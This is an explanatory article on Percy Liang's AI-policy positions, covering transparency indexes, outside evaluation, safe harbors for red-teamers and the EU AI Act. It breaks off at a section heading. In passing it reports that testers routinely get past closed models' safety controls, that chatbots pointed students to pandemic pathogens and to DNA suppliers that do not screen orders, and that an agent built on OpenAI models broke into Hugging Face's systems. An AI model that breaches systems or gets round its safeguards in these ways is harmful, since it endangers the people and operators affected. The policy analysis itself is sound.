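# Percy Liang on AI regulation: transparency, outside evaluation and evidence

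## Percy Liang's position and the alternatives to it

Percy Liang is a professor of computer science at Stanford University and directs its Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which studies the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, he and various co-authors have advised governments on how to regulate those models. They argue that lawmakers should make developers disclose more, let outsiders test the models and gather evidence about harm. They also advise caution about heavier rules whose effects nobody can yet predict. Others in the debate want governments to license the most powerful models, or to test them before release and block the ones that fail.

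According to his Stanford HAI profile, *Percy Liang*, Liang's research aims to make these models more accessible through open-source release and easier to understand through benchmarks. He also has business interests in the field. In a July 2025 policy article in *Science*, he declared ties to Together AI, Simile AI, Arell AI and Virtue AI, and advisory roles with Snowcrash and Humanitas. He co-founded Simile AI and Together AI, which runs a cloud platform for building open-source AI.

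Nearly all of Liang's policy writing is co-authored, often with his Stanford colleague Rishi Bommasani as lead author. Liang put his name to these papers, but a statement in one of them is weaker evidence of his personal view than something he said in an interview.

### Foundation models and the information gap

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that many different applications can be built on. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. Liang coined the term "foundation model", according to *Percy Liang*, a profile published by Common Crawl, a web-archiving nonprofit he advises. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, now uses the term and defines such a model by its broad training data, general output and adaptability to many distinct tasks.

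An AI developer knows what data it trained a model on, how much computing power it used and which tests the model failed. Once the model is on sale, the developer also holds the records of what people do with it. A regulator sees only the product and whatever the company chose to publish. Liang said in an interview, Air Street Press' *Percy Liang on truly open AI*, that companies withhold this information because they don't want to give rivals an edge or be sued over their training data.

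Even the scores that developers advertise on standard tests can be inflated, because a model may have been trained on the test questions. Liang told Air Street Press that he and his co-authors had looked at 30 major language models and found that only 9 came with enough information to rule this out. He gave the example of GPT-4, which solved every programming problem from before 2021 on the site Codeforces and none of the newer ones.

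A legislator who wants to know what a model can do has to ask the firm that the law would regulate. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief that Liang co-wrote, argues that this problem should be fixed first, because rules written without good information about harms will almost certainly fail to achieve their aims.

### The regulatory tools

Common tools for regulating AI include disclosure requirements, registration and third-party audits. A disclosure requirement is a legal duty to give stated information to the public, a government or business customers. California's AB 2013, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024, requires developers to publish information about their training data. Registration is a duty to enter a model or a company on a government list, usually without waiting for approval. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed this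 in 2023 for "sophisticated general-purpose" models. In a third-party audit, someone independent of the developer checks a system against a stated criterion. New York City requires such audits of AI hiring tools and takes its criterion from federal employment practice, under which a tool looks suspect if it selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most favoured group.

Licensing goes further by requiring a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does something similar for medical devices that use AI. It approved the first in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. A capability cap is a legal limit on how powerful a model may be, or on the computing power used to train it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called for such a cap in *Time* in March 2023 and said it should be lowered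 over the years.

These tools overlap. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that an audit works as a licence if a government must review it before a model is released, and that a disclosure rule works as a ban if complying with it is expensive enough. A proposal's label is therefore a poor guide to how burdensome it is.

### The 2023 comments to the US government

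Liang, Bommasani and Daniel Zhang at Stanford, with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton, set out their early position in 2023 in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy. Kapoor and Narayanan summarised the comments in *Three Ideas for Regulating Generative AI* on their blog, AI Snake Oil.

The group first asked for transparency along the supply chain. Data and computing power go into a foundation model, and the model goes into products such as search engines and tutoring software. The group wanted someone to track these links for every product on the market, and it compared this to tracking car parts. When a batch of brakes turns out to be faulty, the US road-safety agency can find and recall the cars that have them. Nobody could do that for a flawed model. Tracking would also show how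 many products depend on the same model, and so how far a single fault could spread.

They then asked for public evaluation, with tests that follow openly stated methods and measure fairness and robustness as well as accuracy. They wanted these tests to cover closed models too, which outsiders cannot download, so they wanted the government to require developers to set up access programmes for outside researchers.

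The group's remaining request concerned open models, which anyone can download and adapt. It wanted federal funding for research on these models, along with guardrails. Developers would have to evaluate an open model before releasing it, and regulators would enforce existing consumer and safety law against companies that build products on it. Governments would also strengthen defenses where misuse causes harm, for instance by helping social media platforms resist disinformation.

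These proposals would still place requirements on the industry, including a legal duty to test before release. They would not give an official the power to review the results and block a release, and most of the disagreement with advocates of licensing is about that power. Liang's later work builds on the same requests, including a transparency index of AI companies, a two-tier proposal for the EU AI Act, and statements on evidence in 2024 and 2025.

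### Which tools would work

Liang and ten co-authors wrote the most detailed study behind this position. It appeared as a brief in November 2023 and as a full article, by Guha and colleagues, in the *George Washington Law Review* in December 2024. They asked whether the technology exists to comply with disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing requirements, and whether any government body could run each of them. They also examined whether a workable rule might still fail to reduce the harm that prompted it, or might serve one goal at the expense of another, as when a privacy rule hides the data that an auditor needs to detect discrimination.

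Guha and colleagues' leading example is biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which gave them the names of four candidate pandemic pathogens and of DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. The result made headlines and fed calls for licensing. Guha and colleagues then browsed Wikipedia and found substantially similar information. They were examining marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools such as search engines already allow. If chatbots add little risk, licensing them would offer little protection, and inspecting the laboratories that fill DNA orders would be more useful. The comparison was fair for the models of 2023, but it cannot establish how much risk later models add.

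Disclosure often takes more work than it appears to, as the paper shows. In 2020 President Trump ordered federal agencies to publish lists of their own AI uses. At most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial recognition system. An earlier inventory had taken some thirty Stanford students more than a year. Disclosures can also go unchecked. After officials stopped sampling food products, the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels came to depend largely on the companies that print them. According to the paper, disclosure works when readers can understand the information, act on it and check it.

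The authors also prefer test results to descriptions of training data, since researchers cannot yet predict a model's behaviour from its data. This is compatible with the NTIA comments, which recommended tracking data, and with Liang's praise for AB 2013, although there is a slight tension. A list of datasets does little to help a hospital choose between diagnostic tools, but a researcher needs it to check whether the advertised test scores are meaningful.

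Registration, if burdensome, would slow down the academics and open-source developers who supply much of what the public knows about foundation models.

Licensing gets the least favourable assessment. An agency can crash-test cars because it knows that people will drive them on roads, but a foundation model has no fixed use, so it is hard to say what tests it must pass. Developers update models constantly, and the agency would have to decide which updates need a new licence. If it sets the threshold by computing power, smaller and more efficient models may fall below it. Developers abroad may ignore the requirement. A costly licence also favours companies that can afford one, so the authors suspect that some companies support licensing to keep competitors out.

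Some of this rests on loose analogy. The median cost cited for bringing a new drug to market, $1.141 billion, covers research and development, so it is weak evidence of what a licence would cost. The objections about standards and updates are stronger, because they follow from how developers build and maintain these models.

They would most like to repair auditing. No federal agency had the staff to audit AI systems, and private auditors depend on the companies that pay them. They suggest paying auditors from a common pool and creating an oversight board like the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies. They pair this with adverse event reporting, which records harms that occur after a model is in use. The FDA already runs such a system for drugs. They advise against a single new agency for all of AI. They deliberately leave politics out of the analysis, including the question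 of which of these tools Congress could pass.

### The case for permission before release

The argument for licensing is that publishing test results informs people but does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and competition gives the company reasons to release it. For some harms, finding out afterwards is too late. Societies license surgeons and nuclear plants for the same reason, since a patient on the operating table cannot judge the surgeon's skill.

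Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for AI licensing in May 2023. That year a group that included OpenAI researchers went further and argued that governments might need to license training as well as release. According to Guha and colleagues, the group reasoned that a check at release would miss a finished model that was stolen, leaked or used only privately by its developer.

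The most developed recent version comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that transparency had been the right policy in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take and a detailed law would probably have missed them. Liang and his co-authors were making a similar argument at the time. Amodei thinks evidence of the risks has since emerged. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws put banks and infrastructure at risk, and he expects biological risks to follow. He now wants mandatory third-party testing for models above a threshold of computing power, and he wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

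Anthropic's detailed plan, the Advanced AI Framework (2026), answers several of the feasibility objections. It applies only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so small developers are exempt. Evaluators would test for only four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. That gives them something definite to test for, even in a model with no fixed use. The framework is also less strict than the essay. It lets legislators choose among enforcement powers and limits on those powers. One limit would normally require the agency to go to court for a remedy. Another would prevent it from acting on its own view of the risk and let it act only on listed violations, such as an unpublished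 report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

Much then depends on the evaluator, and Anthropic concedes what Guha and colleagues had found, that a mature profession of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It also concedes that the computing power needed to build a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. A legislator could start to fill the first gap with the pooled funding that both documents recommend. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that lock in its own dominance. The size thresholds weaken that charge because they spare start-ups, but the rules could still hold back a company that is about to cross the thresholds.

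The federal government has meanwhile improvised its policy. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators and, as the Hoover Institution notes, ruled out any reading of it as mandatory licensing. The same month, the administration restricted Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Supporters of a statute can fairly reply to sceptics that a form of licensing already exists, and that a law could at least supply published criteria and a right of appeal.

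### Liang on licensing and open models

Liang does not appear to have rejected licensing or capability caps in any statement of his own. His preference for lighter tools is inferred from the measures his co-authored proposals include and omit. Kapoor and Narayanan criticised licensing in their blog post about the NTIA comments, but they were referring to their own earlier writing. The closest Liang comes to such criticism is in a December 2023 brief on which he is last author, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). It warns that licensing, like liability for harm that others cause with a model, would probably do disproportionate damage to developers of open models.

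That damage matters to him because he thinks open models make AI safer. In the late 2024 Air Street Press interview, he denied any trade-off and said that "openness is essential for safety." Researchers who can download a model can study it in ways that paid access through a company's server does not allow, and he credited Meta's Llama models with safety work that might not otherwise have happened. Outsiders can audit open systems, as they do the open-source software that runs much of the internet. Openness also spreads power among more builders. He said that testers routinely get past closed models' safety controls within hours.

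Liang reserves "open-source" for models released with full information about their data and code. Llama is only an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produced, but Meta does not release the data. Liang is trying to meet his own standard through the platform he presented in *Marin* at a machine-learning conference in April 2026 (Liang, 2026). Most disclosure rules would require a developer who works this way to publish little that is not already public. A licensing requirement would be a much greater burden. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it when a regulator objects, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so a regulator worried about an open model has to act before its release.

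The same fact is the best argument against Liang. He acknowledged in the interview that people can misuse open models, but said there was "little compelling evidence" that they added risk beyond existing technology for most kinds of misuse. He also said this could change and someone should monitor it. Open models have since become far stronger. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) describes two Chinese releases, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, as the most powerful open-weight models yet and close behind the best American systems. If Amodei is right about what the leading closed models can do to computer networks, downloadable models may soon be able to do the same. In that case, evidence about Llama will not show whether Liang's answer still holds.

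## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and access for outside testers

In October 2023 Liang's center began scoring AI companies on how much they disclose. Rishi Bommasani and Liang assembled the team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Liang has co-authored all three editions so far. The index records what companies choose to publish, and it gives legislators a list of specific things they could require.

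### How the index works

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about each company's flagship model, and each yes earns one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data, human labor, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its design, abilities and risks. The other 36 cover its use, including who the customers are, what the rules forbid, and what the company does when something goes wrong.

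The team asks each company to fill in a report within four weeks. Seven companies did so in 2025. The researchers wrote the reports for six others themselves, using websites, technical papers and regulatory filings, while an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude ran the same search. On average, the agent found extra material on 13 indicators per company and missed material the researchers had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material, so the researchers had to check everything. Two researchers then separately scored each indicator, agreeing 89% of the time and settling the rest by discussion.

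Each company then sees its draft score and has a week to start contesting it. In 2025 companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A company that responds will therefore tend to score higher than an equally open one that doesn't.

One indicator in the index is whether the developer runs a public bug bounty that covers the model. A bug bounty is a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic had one but got no point because it left out key terms. OpenAI got the point because it described its scheme in detail, but that does not show that the scheme catches many flaws.

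The same holds for every indicator, because the index rewards disclosure and not good conduct. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the first edition, illustrates this with data workers' wages. A company that disclosed paying them one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, but one that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it would not.

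### Three editions

| Edition | Companies scored | Who wrote the initial reports | Indicators | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Index team | Original | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | Original | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies (7), index team (6) | Revised | 41 | 95 |

In the first edition, Meta scored highest, with 54 out of 100, and Amazon scored lowest, with 12. Although the scores were low, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) found that 82 of the 100 indicators were each satisfied by at least one company. It concluded that most companies could disclose far more by copying their competitors.

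Six months later, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that the average score had risen by 21 points on the same indicators. This time the researchers asked companies for information instead of searching for it themselves. Companies responded by disclosing information they had never published, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 50 points, while OpenAI gained one. Companies did disclose more, but they did so because the researchers asked, so the rise is weak evidence of how open they ordinarily were.

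In 2025 the average score fell back to 41. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to file a report, down from 74% the year before. No 2026 edition appears to have come out.

The 17-point fall exaggerates the change because the team had rewritten the questions. It left only 9 as they were, added 55 new ones and made many of the rest stricter. A company could once earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

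The set of companies changed too. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their average score fell only six points, from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025. The newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, average under 22, which lowers the overall average. Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, but in 2024 Mistral wrote its own report, about a model anyone could download, and in 2025 the index team wrote the report, about a closed model.

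Information that companies used to disclose but no longer do is better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments) and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed this in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, and its score fell from 60 to 31. Of the six companies scored every time, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025. Those two have clearly become more secretive. The evidence for a decline across the whole industry is weaker, since the six companies' average score is still about seven points higher than in 2023.

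### What stays hidden

Training data has been among the subjects companies disclose least about in every edition. In 2023 no company scored on the copyright status of its data, although a meaningful breakdown would have been enough even if it was incomplete, according to the scoring notes reproduced in Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources*. In 2025 companies earned on average 15% of the points for basic facts about their data, such as its size and the languages in it. Only IBM named the sources it had licensed, though the press had reported many licensing deals.

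Companies disclose almost as little about training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Only IBM and Writer, a US firm that sells AI to businesses, disclosed it for the final training run. Developers reveal the least about compute for the models that outsiders believe used the most. Ten of the 13 companies published none of the key facts about environmental impact, and no company gave detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model.

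Companies are more willing to publish test results, since good ones help sell the product. Twelve of the 13 companies reported tests of their model's abilities. Only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests, and none disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Liang complained about this lack of disclosure in his Air Street Press interview.

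Results on risk are scarcer. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out, and only IBM did so in a form that others could reproduce. Eight companies listed the safeguards added to their models, but only three published evidence of how well those safeguards work. Each company chooses which risks to list and which tests to run, so an auditor would have little basis for comparing two companies' safety claims.

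### Whether the market will fix this

Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to make companies disclose many of these facts, and they suggest that governments consider intervening. The motives for secrecy that Liang named in his interview, competition and lawsuits over training data, support that view. A published risk assessment could also be used against a company in court, and none of these reasons for secrecy will weaken as the industry grows.

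The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index also describes a collective action problem. A company that publishes its model's flaws looks worse than rivals that don't, and a law requiring all of them to publish would remove that disadvantage.

"The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index" is less convincing when it argues that disclosure is largely each company's choice. Its evidence is that IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into a model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. But the choice is easier for some companies than for others. IBM put the total cost of the model it described at $10 million, and a company that has spent far more to build a frontier model has more to lose by explaining how it did so.

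Google made roughly this argument to the index team, saying that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design and data, could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. The worry is reasonable for some indicators, but companies may apply it too broadly. Google and Anthropic both cited security as a reason to withhold other information, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the index's point for that disclosure.

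The market does seem to work for business customers. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places, and all three sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks, so it has reason to ask where the data came from and the bargaining power to get an answer. Someone using a chatbot at home has little use for a table of data sources. The case for requiring disclosure is therefore strongest for facts that matter to people who aren't customers, such as authors whose books went into the training data or towns that share a power grid with a data center. These different needs also mean that a single public document will not serve everyone. A regulator could receive the sensitive figures in confidence while the public got a summary.

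EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the index team matched its 2025 indicators to the official template. Penalties were due to begin in August 2026, so the next edition should show whether the law has changed scores for training data transparency, which three rounds of public ranking barely affected.

The 2023 paper, which Liang co-wrote, says that "transparency is not a viable alternative to substantive change" and criticizes those who promote it as light-touch regulation. A company can, for example, report its emissions every year without reducing them. The paper also warns against broad disclosure requirements that ignore differences in companies' resources and business models.

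### The objection from open-model researchers

Within days of the index's launch, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that it measures how well a company documents a commercial product. To a researcher, by contrast, transparency means releasing the data, the model and the tests so that others can check the work. The critique appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. The critics declared an interest in the result because they had worked on BLOOMZ, one of the models scored, or belonged to institutions that had.

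The critics' best example is GPT-4, which scored 48 overall and got half the points for methods and for basic facts about the model, even though OpenAI had refused to reveal its size, data or training method. BLOOMZ, a research project with extensive public documentation, lost points on questions about customers it did not have. The critics counted more than ten questions that made no sense for such a model and put its proper score at 85.

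The index team replied in correspondence that releasing a model's weights helps a developer on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had scored on five of the six. The team also said it would give points to a developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unfair to expect researchers to disclaim every practice that someone might one day ask about. The critics have the stronger argument about weights. The team's rule on user data is defensible for a company but suits a research project badly.

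The 2025 edition addresses several of these complaints. It scores only companies, on the grounds that academic and nonprofit developers work differently. It treats a test as reproducible only if the developer publishes the code and prompts. The critics had objected that firms renting computers may not know their energy use, and these firms can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does. The paper also reports how much scores changed while companies were contesting them, as the critics had wanted. Nathan Lambert, the critique's lead author, was among the reviewers of the new indicators. Still, each indicator counts the same, so releasing a model's weights adds as much to a company's score as publishing its terms of use.

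EleutherAI also called the index a "mostly pay-to-win game" that large firms would win by hiring people to raise their scores with documents of little value. The results so far do not support this. Amazon, Google and Meta could easily afford the staff, but they scored well below two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs.

IBM comes closer to what the critics feared, since almost every answer it gave copies the format of the sample answers that the index team supplied. Much of the content is still substantive, including a cost breakdown that few rivals would give. Liang's center has partnerships with both IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose them and say that neither affected the scores. The team publishes the full report on each company for anyone to check.

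The journal version of the 2023 index concedes that companies could game it, for example by sharing trivial details on the easier indicators, or use a good score to fend off stricter regulation. The index itself cannot prevent either, because a score cannot show that a disclosure is true or useful.

### Access for outside testers

For that, someone other than the company has to test the model. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI name the outside parties they hire to evaluate risk, while Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba do not. But the company picks and pays these evaluators, and the field has no settled standard for their independence. Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer also disclose that they give outside researchers credits to use their models.

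Terms of service commonly forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, which safety testers often have to do. If a company hasn't invited the testing, it can close the tester's account or threaten to sue, and some researchers drop projects or withhold findings because they fear this. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues, including Liang, asked AI companies for two kinds of protection. A legal safe harbor would commit a company not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbor would protect the same people from losing their accounts. Hundreds of people signed an open letter making the same request.

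A criminal caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher, so the proposal protects only people who follow the rules. Companies would still have to tell researchers from criminals, and an automated system that bans accounts for suspicious prompts will not do this well. Universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, which would also stop companies from admitting only the testers they like.

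Protecting testers from reprisal does not help much if nobody acts on their findings, a problem that Longpre, Liang and more than thirty others address in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The paper borrows from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually knows whom to tell and what to put in the report. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system may have no one to report it to, especially if it is a harmful pattern of behavior rather than a conventional security bug. The paper proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, so that developers can reproduce them and decide which are urgent. It recommends that companies accept reports about a broad range of flaws and give the people who send them a safe harbor. It also calls for a way to share reports with everyone affected, because a prompt that defeats one company's model may well work on its competitors' models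 too.

Companies have adopted these ideas unevenly. The 2025 index added seven indicators on what happens after release, including a bug bounty, a process for reporting flaws and a published policy on legal action against good-faith testers. IBM earned all seven points, Writer six, and AI21 Labs and OpenAI five each. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none, so researchers who test their models have no published assurance about legal action. As with wages, a company earns the point on legal action by disclosing its policy, even if the policy would not protect anyone.

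Governments have done more to get access for their own testers. The US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and the June 2026 executive order added a voluntary scheme. Neither gives university researchers the right to test a model, or to publish the results without the company's permission.

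## Proposals for the EU AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its draft of the EU AI Act, which included duties for companies that develop foundation models. A day later Liang's center published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* by Bommasani, Klyman, Zhang and Liang (2023). It assessed ten leading developers and concluded that they largely did not yet meet those duties.

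### The June 2023 assessment

The researchers found 22 requirements for foundation model developers in the draft and assessed the 12 they could check from public information. These covered data, computing power, the model itself and its deployment. The researchers wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement, so a perfect score was 48. Bommasani and Klyman each scored every company separately. Their agreement was substantial, at 0.74 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), and all four authors settled the final scores in discussion.

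BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience research project, scored highest, with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 got 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 got 25 and Meta's LLaMA got 21, as Tech Brew (2023) reported. Anthropic, AI21 Labs and the German firm Aleph Alpha each scored below 12. Most companies scored poorly on the copyright status of their data, energy use, testing and the handling of risks. The draft would have required developers to explain any risk they had left unmitigated, and none of the ten did. Klyman said in Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) that companies often don't disclose how well their safeguards work, so "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are."

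Open and closed developers had different strengths and weaknesses. EleutherAI, which releases its models openly, got 19 of 20 points for data and computing power. PaLM 2, which Google kept on its own servers, got 11 of 12 for deployment. Use is hard to track once a model is released openly. A company that sells access can track it, but has more reason to hide its data.

"Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?" argued that compliance was feasible. A company that matched the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on every requirement would have earned 42 points. This is reasonable evidence that closed developers could comply, since nothing technical stops OpenAI from describing its data as Hugging Face does. It is weaker evidence for open developers, who cannot easily copy OpenAI's control over deployment.

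The assessment also left out some of the draft's most demanding requirements because outsiders could not check them. Liang and his co-authors acknowledge that their scores therefore understate how hard full compliance would be. They also had to write their own scales, since the draft did not define what would count as adequate. They still wanted the law passed and enforced, and they expected fines to change companies' behavior. Liang thus publicly supported binding regulation shortly before several European governments opposed it.

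### The December 2023 compromise

The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had to agree on the Act before it could become law. By late November 2023, their talks had stalled over foundation models. The Parliament wanted binding requirements, while Spain, which was chairing the Council, wanted extra duties for "high-impact" models only. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a Spanish plan under which the European Commission, the EU's executive, could demand access to a model during an investigation. France, Germany and Italy preferred what they called "mandatory self-regulation", with minimal requirements. The French developer Mistral complained about the cost of compliance, while an association of small European technology firms argued for requirements.

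On December 1, Stanford CRFM published a two-tier proposal by Bommasani, Liang, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Daniel Ho and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They offered it as possible common ground between the negotiators and said it was "not our view on what constitutes ideal regulation". It is therefore better evidence of what Liang would accept in a deal than of what he would choose.

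The lower tier would apply to commercial and well-funded developers, with exemptions for students, hobbyists and noncommercial academic groups. A developer would register each model in a public EU database and publish a transparency report, which would cover:

- the sources and size of the training data, with a summary
- training compute, hardware and training time
- energy use and emissions, or else who runs the hardware and where
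- the model's size, abilities and limitations
- foreseeable risks, the safeguards against them, and reasons for leaving any risk unaddressed
- test results, including on public benchmarks
- where the model is available, and who may use it for what

Products with a user interface would also have to make clear that people were interacting with an AI system and which content was AI-generated.

The authors informally estimated the cost of disclosing each item in the report. They rated 13 of the 16 as "minimal cost", because developers already know such things as their model's size and computing bill. They rated data sources, the data summary, and risks and safeguards as "some cost". They gave no sums of money and left out the cost of legal staff, which matters most for training data, because a lawyer may take longer to clear a disclosure than an engineer takes to write it. Still, they invited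 companies that called the rules expensive to name the costly items, which was fair because the industry had spoken mostly in generalities.

Beyond disclosure, the upper tier would require developers to attack their own models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Developers would also have to give independent auditors access. The AI Office would certify the auditors, so a company could not simply hire a friendly one, and would decide how much access each audit needed. Other duties cover cybersecurity, the suitability and bias of training data, energy efficiency, and safeguards against illegal output. Developers would report harmful events to a central government platform, where users and other outsiders could also report them.

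These are substantive requirements, meaning legal duties that go beyond reporting. The proposal stops short of licensing, because developers would not need official approval before releasing a model. The authors could not estimate the cost of the upper tier, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building and running such a model.

### Compute or impact

The final Act uses training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), to decide which models belong in the upper of its two tiers. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses "systemic risk", its term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Liang and his co-authors wanted the AI Office to set a threshold based on demonstrated impact, such as the number of users, paying customers or products that depend on a model.

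Two invented models show the difference. The authors named no figure for their threshold, so the table assumes one of 50 million users.

| | Training compute | Users | Above 10²⁵ FLOPs? | Above 50 million users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs | 20,000 | Yes | No |
| Model B | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs | 200 million | No | Yes |

By default, the Act puts Model A in the upper tier and leaves out Model B. An impact test does the reverse. The AI Office can still put Model B in the upper tier if it decides to use other criteria that an annex allows, including the numbers of business users and registered end users.

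The authors argued that governments should scrutinize a technology according to its effect on people. If a widely used model gives bad medical advice, many millions of people may receive it, even if the model cost little to train. They pointed to the EU's Digital Services Act, which places its heaviest duties on the largest online platforms. A compute threshold can also miss efficient models, as Guha and colleagues had warned.

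Impact is harder to measure than compute, especially for models that anyone can download. The proposed remedy was to require product developers to declare which models they build on. Counting these declarations would be like counting a paper's citations, which scientists can do even though they can't see everyone who reads it. Liang's group had asked the US government for the same tracking system earlier that year.

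A more serious objection is that an impact test applies only after a model is widely used. If Model A can help someone attack a power grid, a single user could do the damage. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the danger came from the models' capabilities rather than their number of users. Before training ends, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, so a compute threshold, unlike a count of users, can trigger safety duties before a new model is released. Regulators could partly address this by counting the customers whom an established company will move to its next model, but the proposal does not provide for that.

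The compute threshold has also become less suitable over time. In August 2024 only eight models were thought to exceed it. A year later the experts who drafted the EU's safety code, including Schaake, warned that it might cover hundreds within a few years. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to update the threshold and explore measures of capability. Capability is a better criterion than compute or popularity for the dangers that worry advocates of licensing, though someone has to test the model first.

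Impact remains the better test for harms that grow with use, such as bias or bad advice. A law could place a model in the upper tier based on either compute or impact. The Act comes closer to this than the December proposal, which allowed other measures only as a fallback if nobody could measure impact satisfactorily in time.

### What the Act requires

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. That day Bommasani, Hau and colleagues published *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, a count of the Act's requirements for foundation models. Liang was again the last of four authors. They classified each item as a disclosure or substantive requirement, and recorded which developers it covered and who would receive any information disclosed.

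They counted 25 requirements. Most oblige developers to give information to governments or to the companies that build products on their models. Only one requires public disclosure, in the form of a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training data. Developers of models without systemic risk face a single substantive requirement, which concerns copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. Many of the requirements don't apply to open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

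The Act therefore resembles the Stanford proposal in structure but differs in who can see the information. Bommasani and colleagues doubted that disclosures that so few people can see would make companies much more accountable. Although a regulator can act on a confidential file, academics and journalists cannot check whether it has done so.

The authors also noted that the Act omitted two measures from the December proposal: access to models for independent auditors, and a system for users and other outsiders to report harm. Without them, the AI Office would depend heavily on developers for evidence about their own products.

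The Stanford group's compromise proposal dropped the Parliament's specific mention of copyright from the data summary, even though the group's 2023 assessment had found that developers performed worst on disclosing copyrighted data. The final Act also omitted the mention.

### The 2025 Code of Practice

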